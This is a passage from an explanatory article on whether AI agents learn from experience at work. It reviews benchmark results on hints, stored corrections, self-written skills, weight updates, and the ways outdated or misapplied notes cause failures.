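Seventeen combinations of model and harness took the exam twice. In the first run they had one submission per level. In the second, a failed submission brought a hint that named the faulty section of the checklist, and the agent could revise its work once. Here are five of them:

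| Model and harness | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with hint and revision | Ladders finished, with hint and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes Agent | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% |

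The hint and the revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems. Sonnet 5 gained 13 points and finished nearly as many ladders as Opus 5. Qwen3.8-Max gained one point and finished no more ladders than before.

### Learning or plain difficulty?

It is tempting to read 47.7% as a measure of how well the best system learns, but an agent that learned nothing could get the same score. Suppose it passes any level it reaches with probability p. To pass the third level it must also have passed the first two, so its expected share of levels passed is

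$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}.$$

If an agent has a probability p = 0.76 of passing each step it reaches, it would pass 47% of all steps and finish p⁵, or 25%, of the ladders. Opus 5 passed 47.7% and finished 23.3%. Much of the low score is therefore due to the rule that one failure ends the ladder.

Experience may still have helped, because the systems' pass rates rose even though the later levels are more demanding. The average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent that got each item right 99% of the time, independently, would pass 83% of the first-level checklists and 69% of the fifth-level ones. But in the second run, the median system passed the second level on 55% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth level on 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. The agents may have benefited from their earlier work,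 or they may have got that far only on the ladders that suited them.

Finding out would require wiping the notes before each ladder and comparing the results with runs that kept them. The exam's designers describe this comparison but did not run it. It would still not fully show what an agent learns within a ladder, because later levels in 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier ones, and an agent can reopen a file without having learned anything.

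The revisions also provide little evidence about learning. Opus 5 passed 95 of the 120 first levels in the run with one submission per level and 103 in the run with two. If its first submissions were about equally good in both runs, the hint and the second attempt together fixed eight of 25 failures, and a second attempt without a hint might have fixed some of those.

The choice of harness made a bigger difference than the hint. With revisions, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes Agent also used almost twice as many tokens, so its memory is only one possible reason for the higher pass rate.

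### Corrections on tasks that come back

The most encouraging result for stored notes comes from a July study by a company that sells a memory system. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can search about 700 policy documents. The agent went through the full set of tasks four times. After each attempt, it could save a rule of the form "when the customer wants this and behaves like that, do the following". On later attempts, it had to search for saved rules itself.

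| What the agent learned from after each attempt | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (document search only) | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Whether it had succeeded | 10.3% | not tested |
| The same and, after a failure, the correct actions | 17.0% | 39.7% |

The percentages are average success rates over the four rounds. With corrections, Mistral Large's average success rate was 2.6 times what it was with document search alone. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the search-only version never solved, compared with five when it was told only whether it had succeeded. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved before.

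So a frozen model can use corrections when the same task comes back. It is less clear whether it can learn a job this way, because every round used the same tasks and each correction contained the answer. The memory system saved a rule from a correction only if the rule repeated the decisive details, such as product names and amounts, word for word.

Tablan and colleagues give two reasons to think the memory did more than store answers. The simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation. Each model also improved when it read the other's notes, and Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, more than with its own. The second reason is weak, because stored answers would help another model too.

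The first round is a better test of transfer, because by the later tasks the agent's memory already held rules from most of the others. If those rules had helped on new tasks, the agent with memory should have done clearly better in that round. Mistral Large solved nine tasks with corrections and six without memory, and Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. Differences that small could easily be chance. The team suggests that each task depends on its own rule and has little in common with the rest. A firm's depreciation schedules have more in common, so rules might carry over better between them.

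Repeated corrections didn't always work on the same task either. In the fourth round, after as many as three corrections per task, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 48. When Mistral Large solved a task, it solved it again in the next round 65% of the time. The tasks are hard, though, and in the benchmark designers' tests even the best models solved only about 40% of tasks with the necessary documents in context.

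The conditions were also easier than in a workplace, because the feedback was always correct and immediate. A bookkeeper may notice a mistake only at the end of the quarter, or correct it wrongly. Each version ran only once.

A test that changes the details each time can better distinguish learning from memorised answers. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office that generates tasks from 181 templates, varying the names, files and figures. Agents can get some of the information they need only from simulated colleagues. The best of ten models, GLM-5, completed 45% of the tasks, and the team found agents especially weak at seeking out information and learning from experience.

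### Skills that models write for themselves

*SkillLearnBench* also tests whether a lesson works on new versions of a task. A model writes skills after seeing one example, and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them on several versions with different data. Across 20 tasks with 100 versions in total, the agent completed 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. With skills written by models, it averaged between 27% and 31%, depending on the method. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, a gain 45% as large as the gain from human-written skills.

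Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill but could solve with a human-written one. This leaves more room for improvement than ordinary work does, but the comparison between human-written and model-written skills is still useful. About a third of the human-written skills included program code, while almost all the models' skills were only prose. The models' skills left out things that every version of a task required. They weren't too closely tied to the original example, since they worked about as well on new versions.

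The researchers also compared two kinds of feedback. With self-feedback, the model tries the task, reviews its own attempt and revises the skills. With teacher feedback, it can ask questions of a teacher who has access to the human-written skills and gives hints without revealing them. Over four rounds on office tasks with Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose steadily with teacher feedback. With self-feedback, it rose briefly and then fell sharply, probably because the model was rearranging its skills without learning anything new about the task.

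The main results, which come from fewer rounds, are less clear. Averaged over six models and all 20 tasks, accuracy was 31.1% with self-feedback and 27.5% with teacher feedback. The agent opened fewer of the skills that came from teacher feedback, so it may not have seen some of the teacher's advice. Outside information evidently helps only if the model turns it into a skill that the agent then uses. The banking study also suggests that outside information is useful, since corrections helped more than a verdict alone.

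A learned skill can also do harm. The ranges in this table cover the averages of the four methods that the team tested:

| Kind of task | No skills | Skills written by models | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 8.0% | 34.7–39.3% | 81.3% |
| Office tools | 0.0% | 30.9–53.5% | 75.6% |
| Data analysis | 14.7% | 20.9–28.9% | 83.3% |
| Creative content | 0.0% | 14.4–30.0% | 66.7% |
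| Information search | 28.3% | 23.9–32.5% | 55.0% |
| Utilities | 16.7% | 4.2–15.3% | 65.0% |

For utilities, every method did worse than no skills, and for information search one method did. Zhong and colleagues attribute such losses to rigid procedures getting in the way of open-ended work. This is plausible for travel planning, one of the search tasks. But the utility tasks, sorting messy files and running a temperature simulation, seem less open-ended than the creative tasks, such as poster design and Chinese poetry, which gained from every method. Human-written skills did help with the utilities. The table supports Zhong and colleagues' explanation less strongly than it supports the idea that a poor procedure can be worse than none.

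In a small test on office tasks, an agent did worse with skills the model wrote from several examples than with skills it wrote from one. Accuracy was 56.7% with one example, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. The model seems to have written more general advice to fit all the examples and dropped details the agent needed. A bookkeeper's agent might lose details in the same way if it condensed a year of corrections into "always check the firm's policy".

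### Combining notes with weight updates

*MetaClaw*, a system by Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), learns from both written notes, called skills, and training. When an agent has failed several times, a model writes new skills from the failures, and they take effect at once. Training is slower and needs more data. The system does it while the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting, and changes only a LoRA addition to the weights. Whenever new skills are added, the system discards the older training data, because training on it would penalise the model for mistakes that the skills have already fixed.

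The team tested the system on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Skills alone raised accuracy by up to 32% relative to its starting value. With both skills and training, the open model Kimi-K2.5 rose from 21.4% to 40.6%, almost matching GPT-5.2 with neither. A 32% increase would have taken Kimi-K2.5 to only about 28%, so training probably accounts for more than half of its improvement. In part of the test, the agent learned the outcome of each question before the next one, which is far more feedback than most users give.

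### Early mistakes, recent cases and misplaced lessons

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong answer because later tasks start from it. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early wrong conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Such conclusions are easy to keep in their database test, which reorganises the database halfway through and adds a column with current electronics prices but keeps the old one. An agent whose notes refer to the old column still gets a number and no error message. The firm's note about eight years would fail in the same way after a change to ten, because the agent would continue to produce neat but wrong schedules. If each note had a date and a source, the agent could at least tell which of two conflicting rules was newer.

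Agents can also revise their conclusions too readily. In one sales run, an agent scored 0.945 on its forecasts, where 1 is perfect. It concluded that it had overestimated demand in New York and forecast flat sales of a king-size bed frame, about 228 a year through 2039. After scoring 0.936 the next time, it concluded that it had underestimated demand for the bed frame and forecast growth of 16% a year, reaching 499 in 2039. The agent more than doubled its 2039 forecast after its overall score fell by less than 0.01. It should have weighed the latest year against all the earlier ones.

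Part of the measured gain comes from this focus on recent cases. The researchers separated the first case after each change in conditions, such as a new poker opponent, from the cases that followed. On those first cases, GPT-5.4 with a full transcript gained almost nothing from its earlier experience. It improved only after it had seen the new conditions for a while.

Some lessons are correct and still do harm because the agent applies them to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, showed this with an agent that repairs programs. It had learned a useful note about boundary errors, which are mistakes at the edge of a range, such as leaving out the last item in a list. The team compared three ways of using the note and kept everything else the same:

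| Use of the note | Average score on hidden tests |
|---|---|
| On every kind of bug | 0.713 |
| Not at all | 0.775 |
| Only on boundary errors | 0.816 |

The note helped the agent fix the bugs it came from, but it hurt the repair of others so much that the agent did worse overall than it would have without the note. In longer runs, where the agent collected notes on several kinds of bug, separate memories again did better than one shared memory or none. The system tested each proposed note on sample programs before saving it, and the team did not observe it accepting a harmful one.

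This solution depends on labels for the kind of bug in each task and on running the repaired programs to see whether a note helped, and an office usually has no equivalent of either. Nobody labels the bookkeeper's tasks, so the agent has to work out for itself that a note about machines applies to a forklift but perhaps not to a leased lathe.

If an agent is too narrow in judging where its knowledge applies, it wastes what it knows. In the epidemiology test, one agent reached the fifteenth study and found that the study's data didn't directly cover 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had covered the missing characteristics, such as family history and education, but the agent dismissed the groups as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here". It gave all 28 the same survival estimates and scored 0.005, almost exactly what using the study's average for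 everyone would have scored.
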